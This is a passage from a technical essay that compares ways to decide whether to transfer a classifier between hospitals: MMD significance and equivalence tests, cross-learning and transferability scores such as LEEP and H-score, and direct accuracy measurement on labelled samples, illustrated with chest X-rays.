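| Strong noise | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The test detected slight noise about as often as a 5 per cent test raises false alarms, so it had almost no power to detect that change. A simpler method was often better than MMD. It took the probabilities that a trained classifier assigns to each image, compared them between the two datasets one class at a time, and corrected for the number of comparisons. With 1,000 images, it detected 70 per cent of shifts.

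Roschewitz and colleagues revisited these methods on medical images, including chest X-rays, with up to 2,000 reference images in most experiments and 200 repetitions of each. They found that the better method depended on the kind of shift. When the proportion of patients with the disease changed, comparing the classifier's outputs worked best, and MMD on image features detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. When the scanner or the mix of patients changed, MMD did better. For example, output comparison detected fewer than 5 per cent of the changes in the proportion of women among X-ray patients. MMD detected 85 per cent of them with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000, but only on features from networks trained on images without labels. It performed worse on features from the pneumonia classifier itself.

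That last result is a smaller problem for a hospital deciding whether to reuse a classifier than for someone who wants to detect every change. If the distribution of the classifier's final features has not changed, neither has the distribution of its answers. An MMD test on those features will ignore some changes that make no difference to the classifier. A test on general image features will pick up more changes, including many harmless ones. The p-value will not show which kind of change either test has found.

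### Dimension and the choice of kernel

Power also depends on the number of features. Reddi and colleagues showed that in high dimensions the MMD estimate remains close to the true value, but the true value moves closer to zero, so it becomes harder to distinguish from zero. Many people had believed that MMD avoided this problem because the bound on its estimation error does not depend on dimension.

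Reddi and colleagues argue that how the test's power changes with dimension depends on what one holds constant. Suppose two one-dimensional normal distributions have means one standard deviation apart. In higher dimensions, one could shift every coordinate by that amount or only the first. Shifting every coordinate gives the test more evidence with each added dimension, and some earlier simulations that seemed to show robust power did this. Reddi and colleagues instead held constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, which for these normal distributions means shifting only one coordinate. Power then fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried.

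For this example they also derived a simple approximation. If the distributions have standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions and their means are a distance δ apart, a bandwidth of the order that the median heuristic chooses gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2\,(d+2)\,e}.$$

For a shift of one standard deviation, the squared MMD is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions, 0.004 in 100 and 0.0004 in 1,000. The random variation in the estimate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d for d dimensions, so a test in 100 times as many dimensions needs roughly ten times as many points to detect the same shift. The median heuristic gave the best bandwidth for these normal distributions, but for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths gave more power.

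One remedy is to reduce the number of features first. Rabanser and colleagues used 32 features, and Roschewitz and colleagues kept 32 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. This works unless the shift lies mainly in the discarded directions.

Another option is to choose the kernel that gives the test the most power. In large samples, power depends mainly on the ratio of squared MMD to the standard deviation of its estimate. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes setting aside part of the data, finding the kernel that makes the estimated ratio largest on it, and running the test on the rest. The split is necessary because a kernel chosen to separate two particular samples will separate them even if they differ only by chance. For high-dimensional data, Liu's thesis recommends a deep kernel, which comes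 from a neural network trained in this way.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tried a deep kernel on a collection of 130,486 photographs of the retina. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, it detected a shift towards patients with other illnesses every time, but a shift in image quality only 42 per cent of the time. On images of the same resolution, a network trained to tell the two groups apart detected the quality shift 98 per cent of the time. A learned kernel also requires target images for training, which the hospital can hardly spare if it has only a few hundred. Roschewitz and colleagues decided against one because it must be retrained for every new test set.

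A third approach avoids splitting the data by combining many kernels in one test. The aggregated test in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) uses ten bandwidths. MMD-FUSE combines the values from all the kernels into a soft maximum, which depends mostly on the largest values. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that the plain maximum is less suitable because it rises with every kernel added, relevant or not. Applying the reshuffling to the combined statistic keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent however many kernels it includes.

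Researchers have not settled on one of these methods. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) still includes the median heuristic, kernels selected on a split, two combined tests and classifier-based tests as separate competitors in its experiments. For the hospital, a combined test is probably the most sensible default, since it needs no training images and does not rely on one bandwidth being right. But better kernels only reduce the number of points needed to detect a given difference. Gretton and colleagues show by example that no test can guarantee detection at a fixed sample size. They draw m² points from a distribution P and define Q as the distribution that picks one of those points at random. P and Q can be very different, since Q can take at most m² values. Yet m draws from Q will all be different points more than 60 per cent of the time, and are then a sample from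 P.

### Too little data and too much

Liu and Gandy make two objections to using such a test to conclude that distributions are similar. If the test does not reject, it may lack power, so this is not evidence that the distributions match. And if the samples are large enough, the test will always reject in practice, because no two real datasets have exactly the same distribution.

A small shift illustrates both. Suppose the X-rays differ in a single feature, which is normally distributed at both hospitals but has a mean 0.1 standard deviations higher at the second. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the true squared MMD is 0.0019. The table gives the approximate threshold and power of a 5 per cent test, based on the large-sample theory above.

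| Images from each hospital | Threshold for squared MMD | True squared MMD | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.0019 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0019 | almost 100% |

With 100 images, the test would miss the shift ten times out of eleven. The threshold is eight times the true discrepancy, so "no shift detected" rules out only much larger differences. With 10,000 images, the hospital would almost certainly conclude that the datasets differ and might reject the classifier. The X-rays and the classifier are the same in every row. A hospital that wanted to adopt the classifier could make it more likely to pass by testing fewer images, which is a bad property for a safety check.

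The shift in this example is also too small to matter much, since only about 4 per cent of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the feature is the classifier's only input and a given value still gets the same diagnosis, the classifier's accuracy cannot change by more than about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the p-value would still be as small as the number of reshuffles allows.

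Rabanser and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Their tests detected a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, which people generally treat as a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. Comparing the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In COIL-100, which contains photographs of objects from all sides, they used views from 0 to 175 degrees as source data and the remaining views as target data. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

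More data will not settle the matter, because it causes the second problem. By Gretton and colleagues' theory, the smallest MMD that the test can detect shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This is useful for finding out whether two distributions are identical, as a scientist comparing two tissue types might want to do. But the hospital already knows that its X-rays are not identical to the other hospital's, because the patients are different people and probably someone else positioned them in front of a different machine.

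A defender of the test can reply that the hospital should choose its sample size deliberately. It could decide that a shift of half a standard deviation is the smallest that matters, and collect just enough images to detect it nine times out of ten. In the example above this takes about 115 images from each hospital, and the test would then reject the harmless shift of 0.1 only about one time in ten. This is much better than testing however many images happen to be available, but someone has to decide how large a shift matters, and that can't be determined from the null distribution. After deciding, the hospital can also reverse the hypotheses, as Liu and Gandy propose, and require evidence that the shift is smaller than that.

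## The case for a test of equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two datasets differ too much, and declares them similar only if the data give strong evidence against that. Someone first has to choose the equivalence margin θ, which marks the largest MMD they would tolerate. The hypotheses are then

$$H_0: \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \ge \theta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) < \theta.$$

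Rejecting the null hypothesis now supports similarity. The 5 per cent significance level limits the chance of the mistake that matters most to the hospital, which is declaring the X-rays similar when they are at least θ apart. Testing fewer images no longer makes it easier to pass, because weak evidence is not enough to reject the hypothesis that the X-rays differ.

Drug makers have used such tests since the 1980s. A company selling a cheaper version of an existing drug must show that the two have nearly the same effect, and a small trial that finds no difference does not show this. Hauck and Anderson proposed an equivalence test for these trials in 1984. Schuirmann's 1987 procedure checks separately that the new drug does not fall too far below the old one or rise too far above it. Regulators usually want evidence that the average amount reaching the blood is between 80 and 125 per cent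 of that from the established drug. A doctor can judge whether those limits are sensible, but it is much harder to judge whether an MMD of 0.2 between two sets of X-rays is tolerable.

### An allowance for sampling error

The hospital cannot simply check whether the observed MMD is below θ, since it might be low by luck. Liu and Gandy add an allowance for sampling error and compare the total with the margin:

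1. Compute the MMD between the two samples, using the biased estimate and taking the square root.
2. Draw m points with replacement from the m source points, so that some points appear several times and others not at all. Compute the MMD between this resample and the original source sample.
3. Do the same with the target sample, and add the two distances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums. This is the allowance.
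5. Declare the datasets similar if the MMD from step 1 plus the allowance is below θ.

If W_i is the number of times that step 2 draws the point x_i, the squared distance in that step is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}(W_i-1)(W_j-1)\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

We can't compute the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from, because that distribution is unknown. But Liu and Gandy prove that, in large samples, the distance between a resample and the sample varies in the same way.

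The allowance is sufficient because MMD obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One can travel from the source distribution P to the target distribution Q by way of the two samples, written here with hats:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \le \mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q).$$

The middle term is the observed value, and S is the sum of the other two terms. The allowance estimates the 95th percentile of S. If the true MMD is at least θ but the test still declares similarity, then the observed value plus the allowance is below θ, while the observed value plus S is at least θ. S must therefore exceed the allowance, which happens only 5 per cent of the time.

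With the four points from the first section, the allowance is so large that the test cannot establish similarity at any margin. A resample of {0, 1} is {0, 1} half the time, at distance 0, and otherwise {0, 0} or {1, 1}, at distance 0.44. The same distances apply to {1, 2}. Both samples are therefore 0.44 from their resamples a quarter of the time, so the 95th percentile of the sum is 0.89. Adding this to the observed MMD of 0.66 gives about 1.5, which is more than 1.41, the upper limit for an MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

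In the one-feature example from the previous section, where the shift was a harmless 0.1 standard deviations, the allowance is about 1.9/√n with n images from each hospital. If the hospital would tolerate a shift of up to half a standard deviation, the margin is an MMD of 0.22. With 100 images from each hospital, the observed MMD would be around 0.1, most of it noise, and the allowance would be 0.19. Their sum, 0.29, is above the margin, so the hospital could not declare the X-rays similar. With 1,000 images from each, the sum would be about 0.11 and the X-rays would pass. More images make a harmless shift easier to accept, whereas under a significance test they make it easier to reject.

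The test is cautious. The triangle inequality gives the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction, and this seldom happens. The self-comparisons in the biased estimate also raise the observed value in small samples, which makes similarity harder to establish. Liu and Gandy prove that, as both samples grow in proportion, the probability of declaring similarity goes to 0 if the true MMD is above the margin, to 1 if it is below, and to a limit of at most 5 per cent if it equals the margin. These limits hold for a fixed pair of distributions, so they do not give a sample size at which the error rate is right for every pair.

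### Why the normal approximation accepts too often

Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021), in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, had already proposed a less cautious test. They compare the characteristic functions of the two distributions, which are the frequency breakdowns described in the first section, so their distance is a squared MMD under another name. With n points in each sample, they declare similarity at the 5 per cent level if

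$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}^2} \le \theta^2 - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where σ̂/√n is the estimated standard error of the squared MMD. Liu and Gandy extend this test to samples of different sizes, which transfer learning needs because the source sample is usually the larger one.

This version has more power because it uses the estimated spread of the statistic instead of a worst case. But it requires the estimate to be approximately normal, which holds in large samples if the two distributions differ by a fixed amount. If they are identical, the estimate has the skewed null distribution from the previous section, and the σ in the formula is zero. A small margin puts the decision close to that case. The standard error then leaves out much of the real variation, so the formula subtracts too small a safety margin. The usual estimate of σ can also be too low, so the test can declare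 similarity much more often than its significance level allows.

Chen and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 300 points in up to six dimensions. The error rates mostly stayed under control, except in a few cases with higher dimensions and smaller samples. In their experiment with normal distributions, however, they set the margin at the distance between two distributions whose means differ by two standard deviations in every coordinate. Someone reusing a classifier would normally want a much smaller margin, where the approximation is worse.

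Liu and Gandy tested smaller margins using the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of MMD that compares a sample with a distribution whose formula is known. They drew 200 points from a normal distribution and set the margin at the discrepancy produced by a mean shift of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6 standard deviations. The normal version declared equivalence too often near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version controlled the error rate better but had less power.

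### Where the margin comes from

Liu and Gandy also propose a rule for choosing the margin. The user picks a tolerated distance θ′ and two error rates. One, α, is the probability of declaring similarity when the datasets are at least θ apart. The other, β, is the probability of failing to declare it when they are no more than θ′ apart. The margin is then

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{1-\alpha} + \eta_{1-\beta},$$

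where η₁₋α and η₁₋β are percentiles of the bootstrap sums from step 4. With α at 5 per cent and β at 20 per cent, they are the 95th and 80th. By the triangle inequality again, the observed MMD exceeds the true one by at most S. If the datasets are within θ′ of each other, the observed value is therefore below θ′ + η₁₋β with a probability of at least 1 − β, and adding the allowance η₁₋α still leaves the total below θ.

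They tested the rule with a θ′ of zero and these error rates, so the test should recognise identical distributions at least 80 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the samples came from two normal distributions with equal variances and different means. The other used 784-pixel MNIST images. Its source contained only the digit 1, and its target was a mixture of 1s and 3s in which the share of 3s rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

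In both experiments, the bootstrap test kept false declarations of similarity within the limit and recognised identical distributions nearly every time. The normal version declared similarity too often, which Liu and Gandy attribute on MNIST to the number of dimensions. They ran each setting only 100 times, so an observed error rate of 5 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 11 per cent. That many runs can show that the normal version's error rate is too high, but not that the bootstrap version's rate is exactly right.

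The MNIST experiment also shows how a useful margin could be set. If the bandwidth stays fixed, the MMD is proportional to the share of 3s, so a target with 10 per cent 3s is a tenth as far from the source as a target made up entirely of 3s. Any margin therefore corresponds to a share of 3s. For a model that recognised every 1 and no 3s, that share would also be its error rate, so a user who could accept 2 per cent errors could choose the margin that corresponds to 2 per cent 3s. Liu and Gandy's rule bases the margin on the sampling error instead.

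Substituting the rule into the test shows the consequences. The datasets pass if the observed MMD plus η₁₋α is below θ′ + η₁₋α + η₁₋β. The allowance η₁₋α appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q) < \theta' + \eta_{1-\beta}.$$

The significance level α no longer affects which datasets pass. A hospital that chose 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent would get the same result but report a larger margin. With θ′ at zero, the datasets pass if the observed MMD is not large compared with sampling error. This is very close to failing to reject in a significance test. In the one-feature example, identical datasets would pass about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary 5 per cent test.

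The table compares the rule with a fixed margin of 0.22, the value for a shift of half a standard deviation. The last two columns give the approximate probability of declaring the X-rays similar when the true shift is the harmless 0.1.

| Images from each hospital | Margin from the rule | Mean shift at that margin, in standard deviations | Similar under the rule | Similar with a fixed margin of 0.22 |
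|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 90% | under 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Under the rule, the hospital can once again improve its chances by testing fewer images. With 100 images, it could still validly say with 95 per cent confidence that the MMD is below 0.34. But that permits a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, and the calculation does not show whether the classifier would still work after such a shift. With 10,000 images, the rule would almost always fail to declare similarity because of a shift that hardly matters. Liu and Gandy's theorem implies this, since the probability of passing goes to 0 for any datasets farther apart than θ′, and when θ′ is zero, that means any datasets that differ at all.

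A positive θ′ removes this problem, but someone has to choose it. Chen and colleagues call the threshold "heavily context-dependent". Liu and Gandy leave a more intuitive interpretation of the margin to future work, and suggest relating it to explicit criteria like those in drug trials. The equivalence test does not depend on their rule. A hospital that could justify a margin of 0.22 beforehand would get the verdicts it should want, which are in the last column.

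### Margins tied to the model's errors

A margin is easier to justify if it limits how much worse the model can get. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, studies source data that the user has reweighted to resemble the target. Equal weights give the ordinary comparison of source and target. The user lists functions of the input that matter for the task and sets a tolerance for the difference between each function's source and target averages. MMD corresponds to choosing the unit ball of functions from the first section. Target inputs then arrive one at a time, and the user confirms a match once the confidence intervals for all the target averages lie within the tolerances. The intervals are wide enough to stay valid however often the user checks them. If any true difference exceeds its tolerance, the probability of ever confirming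 a match is at most 5 per cent.

Choi connects the tolerance to performance for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that should contain the right one, say, 90 per cent of the time. Each input has some probability that its set contains the right answer. If the average of this probability differs by at most 0.02 between the reweighted source and the target, for every threshold that could define the sets, the mismatch lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points. Calibrating the sets on a finite sample adds a further error. The guarantee assumes a pure input shift, and in practice one has to estimate this probability from labelled source data.

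In Choi's simulations, the result depended heavily on the list of functions. Weights that corrected the means of only five of the twenty features always passed when the user checked those five, and never when the user checked all twenty. The checks also need a lot of data. With exactly the right weights, five features and a tolerance of a quarter of a standard deviation, 91 per cent of runs had confirmed the match after 1,200 target inputs, and the median run that did so needed 912. Our hospital, with a few hundred X-rays, would usually have run out of them before confirming a match. In an experiment with only 200 source points, the source averages were too uncertain in 30 per cent of runs for any number of target inputs to confirm a match within the tolerance.

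Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, compute an upper bound on how much an adapted model would change the error on the target, instead of setting a margin on MMD. They replace the old model only if the bound guarantees an improvement. MMD enters the bound multiplied by a factor that depends on the models. In one simulation, the adapted model lowered the target error by 57.6 percentage points, but a bound that used only the size of the MMD did not guarantee an improvement in any of 1,000 runs. A version that also used the direction of the shift guaranteed one in every run. With image-recognition networks, the term for the shift alone averaged 45.9 percentage points, far too large to justify any update. Ariq and colleagues also prove that unlabelled inputs are not enough to bound the effect of concept shift, so the user has to assume a limit on it or check some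 labels.

The same MMD can therefore be harmless for one model and serious for another. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when estimating how much an update trained on shifted data could change a model's performance on the original data. Its penalty for the shift multiplies a distance between the datasets, which can be MMD, by a measure of how sharply the model's loss responds to changes in the input. A margin for the hospital would also have to depend on both the classifier and the X-rays.

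Some recent work looks at performance directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on neural networks for tabular data, includes shifts in income and hospital readmission data that do not hurt accuracy. It supplements a measure of distributional difference with a direct estimate of the loss in accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), on diagnosing why models get worse, defines performance by whether the model classifies each case correctly. A tolerance for lost accuracy is easier to choose than a tolerance for MMD. A radiologist could say whether two extra missed pneumonias per hundred patients are acceptable, but measuring the increase directly would require diagnoses for some of the hospital's own X-rays.

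## The case for measuring performance instead

The hospital wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong, and MMD is only indirect evidence of that. Critics of distances argue that transfer depends on the model, the task and the training method as well as on the two sets of inputs, so one should judge it from predictions. A distance between two hospitals' data is the same whichever training method one uses, but the effect of transfer can differ. In *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) used records from other hospitals to help predict which intensive care patients at one hospital would survive. With one of the source hospitals, pooling the records reduced the error by 4.8 per cent relative to the error without transfer, while TrAdaBoost, a method that repeatedly lowers the weight of source patients the model gets wrong, increased it by 14.4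 per cent.

*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) defines negative transfer separately for each algorithm, by comparing the algorithm's results with and without the source data. The number of target labels also affects this comparison. More labels improve the model trained on the target alone, which makes that model harder to beat with transfer, but they also help an algorithm find which parts of the source data are useful.

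However, *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* explains that the architecture of source models may make little difference if they are large and well trained, and that one could define a dataset's transferability as the best result that any model trained on it achieves. This definition is reasonable for choosing a dataset to train on, but it helps less when another hospital has already trained the model.

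### A small labelled sample

The simplest direct measurement is to pick some of the hospital's own X-rays at random, ask a radiologist to diagnose them, and count how many the classifier gets right. If the proportion correct among n images is p, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 per cent, a margin of 8 percentage points. Labelling 400 images would reduce the margin to 4 points, and labelling about 1,500 would reduce it to 2. Because the hospital's own radiologists make the diagnoses, the result also reflects concept shift, which MMD does not detect.

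A hundred labels are enough to detect a serious problem. If the classifier was 90 per cent accurate at the first hospital, getting 80 out of 100 right at the second is good evidence that it does worse there. Showing that it is good enough takes more labels. Suppose the second hospital requires strong evidence that the accuracy is above 75 per cent. This is an equivalence test with the margin stated as an accuracy. At the 5 per cent level, the classifier must get at least 83 of 100 images right, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would pass only about a quarter of the time. With about 440 images, it would pass four times out of five.

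Overall accuracy can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If only 10 of the 100 patients have pneumonia and the classifier finds 8 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of cases it finds runs from 44 to 97 per cent. The hospital needs enough patients with pneumonia to measure missed cases well, however many healthy patients it has.

The test is also harder if the hospital intends to train the model further. It then needs separate images for training and testing, and should compare the result with a model trained on the target data alone. Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026), in *RADAR*, call the difference in accuracy the transfer gain. Measuring it for every combination of sources soon takes a lot of computation. With one target and five possible sources, there are 32 combinations, including the one with no source, and each requires a training run. Researchers have therefore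 developed scores that take less computation but still use labels.

### The Cross-Learning Score

Sun and colleagues' Cross-Learning Score measures how badly each dataset's model does on the other dataset. It needs labels for both, and works as follows:

1. Train a model on the source data and measure its error on the target data, e(s→t).
2. Train a model on the target data and measure its error on the source data, e(t→s).
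3. Estimate the error that each model makes on new data from its own dataset, e(s) and e(t). This uses cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of a dataset and tests on the rest.
4. Average the two increases in error:

$$\mathrm{CLS} = \tfrac12\big(e_{s\to t}-e_t\big)+\tfrac12\big(e_{t\to s}-e_s\big).$$

Suppose the source model makes errors on 26 per cent of target cases and the target model on 20 per cent. On source cases, the target model makes errors on 14 per cent and the source model on 12 per cent. Using the other dataset's model raises the error rate by 6 points on target cases and 2 points on source cases, so the score is 0.04.

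This estimate approximates the loss from applying the best possible rule for one dataset to the other. Sun and colleagues calculate that loss for datasets in which a straight boundary separates two classes. If the inputs in both datasets have the same symmetrical normal distribution and the labels contain almost no noise, the loss is approximately the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees. Boundaries 18 degrees apart give a loss of 0.1, and boundaries at right angles give 0.5. The true MMD between the inputs is zero whatever the angle.

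The estimate depends on the kind of model one trains, so Sun and colleagues recommend combining several and giving more weight to those with lower cross-validation error. The combined estimate can still be wrong. In one simulation, a point's class depended on its distance from the centre, and the true score was 0.11. The combined estimate was 0.06, even with 1,000 points in each dataset, because the models learned the circular boundary poorly.

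### Positive, ambiguous and negative zones

The score sorts sources into three zones. Sources that score zero or less are in the positive transfer zone and should help. The negative zone begins at 3.72 times the standard error of the baseline, which is the average of the two cross-validation errors. Scores in between are ambiguous. Sun and colleagues chose 3.72, the 99.99th percentile of the standard normal distribution, so that random variation in cross-validation would very rarely put a harmless source in the negative zone.

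In theory the score cannot be below zero, because no rule can do better on a dataset than the best rule for it. An estimated score can be below zero, either by chance or because a large source sample trains a better model than a small target sample does. The lower boundary makes no allowance for chance, which can put a slightly harmful source in the positive zone or a perfectly good one in the ambiguous zone.

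The upper boundary has the opposite problem. With 86 target patients, 1,000 source patients and an error rate of 30 per cent in both datasets, it is nearly 0.10, so a source that increased the error by 9 points in each direction would still count as ambiguous. As with a significance test, a small sample makes harm harder to show, though an ambiguous result is at least a warning.

### What the score predicted

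In seven simulated settings with 200 points in each dataset, Sun and colleagues varied how similar the source and target were. The average score ranked the levels of similarity perfectly in all seven. In five settings, only the relation between inputs and labels changed, so two distances between inputs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, had a rank correlation of zero with similarity. When the inputs changed too, in a mixture of normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance had a rank correlation of 0.97. In every setting, the benefit from transfer fell steadily as the score rose.

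Sun and colleagues mention MMD but did not include it in these comparisons. It would also have failed in the five settings where the inputs stayed the same, whatever the kernel. How it would have compared in the other settings or on real data is unknown.

Sun and colleagues took their real data from American intensive care units. Their target was the hospital with the highest mortality after intensive care, which had only about 86 patients after they balanced the numbers of survivors and deaths. Of ten source hospitals, six scored in the positive zone and four in the ambiguous zone. The researchers then tried pooling, TrAdaBoost and two other transfer methods with each source.

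| | Positive zone (6 hospitals) | Ambiguous zone (4 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals for which pooling reduced the error | 6 | 3 |
| Average reduction in error from pooling | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Trials of any method that reduced the error | 18 of 24 | 10 of 16 |
| Hospitals for which all four methods reduced the error | 1 | 2 |

The positive sources did only slightly better on average, and nine of the ten hospitals helped when their records were pooled. Always pooling would have done almost as well as following the score. No source scored in the negative zone, so this experiment could not test whether the score's warnings are accurate.

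An experiment with images used 606 pictures of dogs and wolves as the target. For deep networks, the method trains one shared network on both datasets to produce the features, then trains a separate final layer on each. Without this step, it would count as harm some differences that fine-tuning removes. The method classed a larger collection of dogs and wolves as ambiguous, and using it reduced the target error by 5.0 per cent. The method classed cats and dogs as negative, and also horses and camels, and using them increased the error by 7.9 and 9.0 per cent respectively. These results fit the zones, but they cover only three source datasets.

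The larger dog and wolf collection also shows a drawback of averaging the two directions of transfer. Transfer from the target back to the source increased error on the source by 11.0 per cent, which doesn't matter to someone who only cares about the target. A weighted version of the score can ignore that direction. A more basic limitation is that anyone with enough labels to train a model on the target can also try the transfer and measure the result, so the score mainly saves work when there are many sources or methods to try.

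### LEEP and H-score

Other scores use target labels without training a model on the target. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, pass the labelled target data once through a classifier trained on the source. For each source class z, they calculate how often each target label y goes with it, weighting each image by the probability that the classifier gives to z. These frequencies, P̂(y | z), turn the classifier's output into a prediction of the target label, and the score is the average log-probability of the true labels:

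$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,p_z(x_i)\Big),$$

where p_z(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to source class z for image x. A score nearer zero is better. In transfer from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, to the smaller CIFAR-100, the correlation between LEEP and the accuracy actually achieved was up to 30 per cent better than that of the best competing score.

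LEEP is suited to models that will be trained further. A classifier that is always certain, and is right for 80 per cent of the images it labels "pneumonia" and 80 per cent of those it labels "clear", has a LEEP of −0.50. If its two labels were swapped, it would be wrong 80 per cent of the time but its LEEP would still be −0.50, because LEEP uses the frequency of each true label among the images given each predicted label, and those frequencies would swap too. For a hospital that wants to use the classifier unchanged, counting its mistakes is better.

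H-score, unlike LEEP, is calculated from the source model's features (*Active Transferability Estimation*, 2024). It is high when the average features of different classes are far apart and the features do not duplicate one another. Calculating it requires the covariances between all the features. The last layer of a ResNet-18 network has 512 features, so more than 130,000 variances and covariances must be estimated, perhaps from a hundred images. *Newer is not always better* (2021) attributes much of H-score's poor record to the difficulty of estimating so many values from so few images, and finds that a more stable estimate of the covariances often makes it one of the best scores.

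Both scores need the source model but not the source data, which is an advantage over MMD. The first hospital, for example, may be willing to share its classifier but not its patients' X-rays. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) notes that people often lack access to a model's training data, and that distribution-matching methods can take a great deal of computation.

### Unstable rankings in medical imaging

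The strongest evidence against relying on these transferability scores comes from *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, August 2026). The study tested seven of the scores, including LEEP and H-score, on eight medical image datasets. For each target dataset, the researchers used the scores to rank twelve ResNet-18 source models trained on other medical images or on ImageNet. They computed each score on all the target's training images and on random samples of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of them, with five samples of each size. They then fine-tuned every source model and compared the rankings with the actual results.

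The rankings changed considerably from one small sample to another. On samples of 5 per cent of a breast ultrasound dataset, about 27 images each, LEEP ranked one source first or fifth depending on the sample. LogME, which measures how well a linear model on the source features explains the target labels, ranked a model trained on blood cells first in four samples and last in the fifth. LEEP was the most stable score on small datasets, but its consistency here was not evidence of accuracy. It ranked the same blood-cell model last all five times, while fine-tuning placed that model third, sixth or tenth, depending on the training images.

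Agreement between the scores and the fine-tuning results was low for all eight targets, even when the scores used all the training images. The scores aim to predict accuracy, so Claßen and colleagues also checked them against AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and found low agreement on both measures. None of the scores indicates when transfer would be worse than training on the target alone.

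This is a weaker objection to direct measurement, but measured rankings can also be unreliable. On the breast images, a model pre-trained on colon tissue came second in accuracy and eleventh in AUROC. The test set had only 156 images, which gives an accuracy of 83 per cent a margin of error of about 6 points. The best and worst sources were 11 points apart, so much of the ranking may be noise. On the blood-cell images, every source reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so it hardly mattered which came first.

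On the pneumonia X-rays, the choice of source did matter. Accuracy on the 624 test images ranged from 83.3 per cent for the model pre-trained on colon tissue to 95.7 per cent for the one pre-trained on ImageNet. The model pre-trained on chest X-rays reached 88.8 per cent, below the 94.1 per cent of the one pre-trained on blood cells, although the two had almost the same AUROC. Fine-tuning all the sources for this target used 2.61 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as an oven uses in an evening. A hospital with a small dataset can therefore try every source and does not need to predict the result.

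Claßen and colleagues used only one type of network and a standardised collection of images, so the scores may work better with other networks or images. But *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* also finds little agreement on which score is most reliable, and reports that small changes in an experiment can change which one performs best.

### When labels are missing

People who use MMD reply that labels are often missing when someone has to decide whether to transfer a model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, attribute this to obstacles such as annotation cost and privacy concerns. Sometimes labels are missing because the outcome has not happened yet. A bank that wants to reuse a model from another country may have to wait years to find out which borrowers default.

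This is a good reason to compute MMD, but MMD does not replace labels. *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment* (2020) found that negative transfer was more likely when an algorithm had no target labels. Adding a few labelled examples to a method that aligns source and target features largely prevented negative transfer.

A better argument for the unlabelled check is that it can show where labels would be most useful. A hospital with ten candidate classifiers and a radiologist free for one day could use MMD to choose two or three to test first. It could also use the witness function, which shows where the two datasets differ, to find X-rays unlike the source data.

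Suppose a fifth of the X-rays are of this kind, and the classifier is right on 40 per cent of them and 90 per cent of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. A random sample of 100 X-rays would include about 20 unusual ones, enough to estimate the accuracy on them to within 21 points. If the hospital labels 50 of each kind instead, that margin falls to 14 points. Weighting the two accuracies by each kind's share of all the X-rays gives the overall accuracy to within 7 points, slightly better than the 8 points from the random sample. The hospital would also know which patients it should not use the classifier for.

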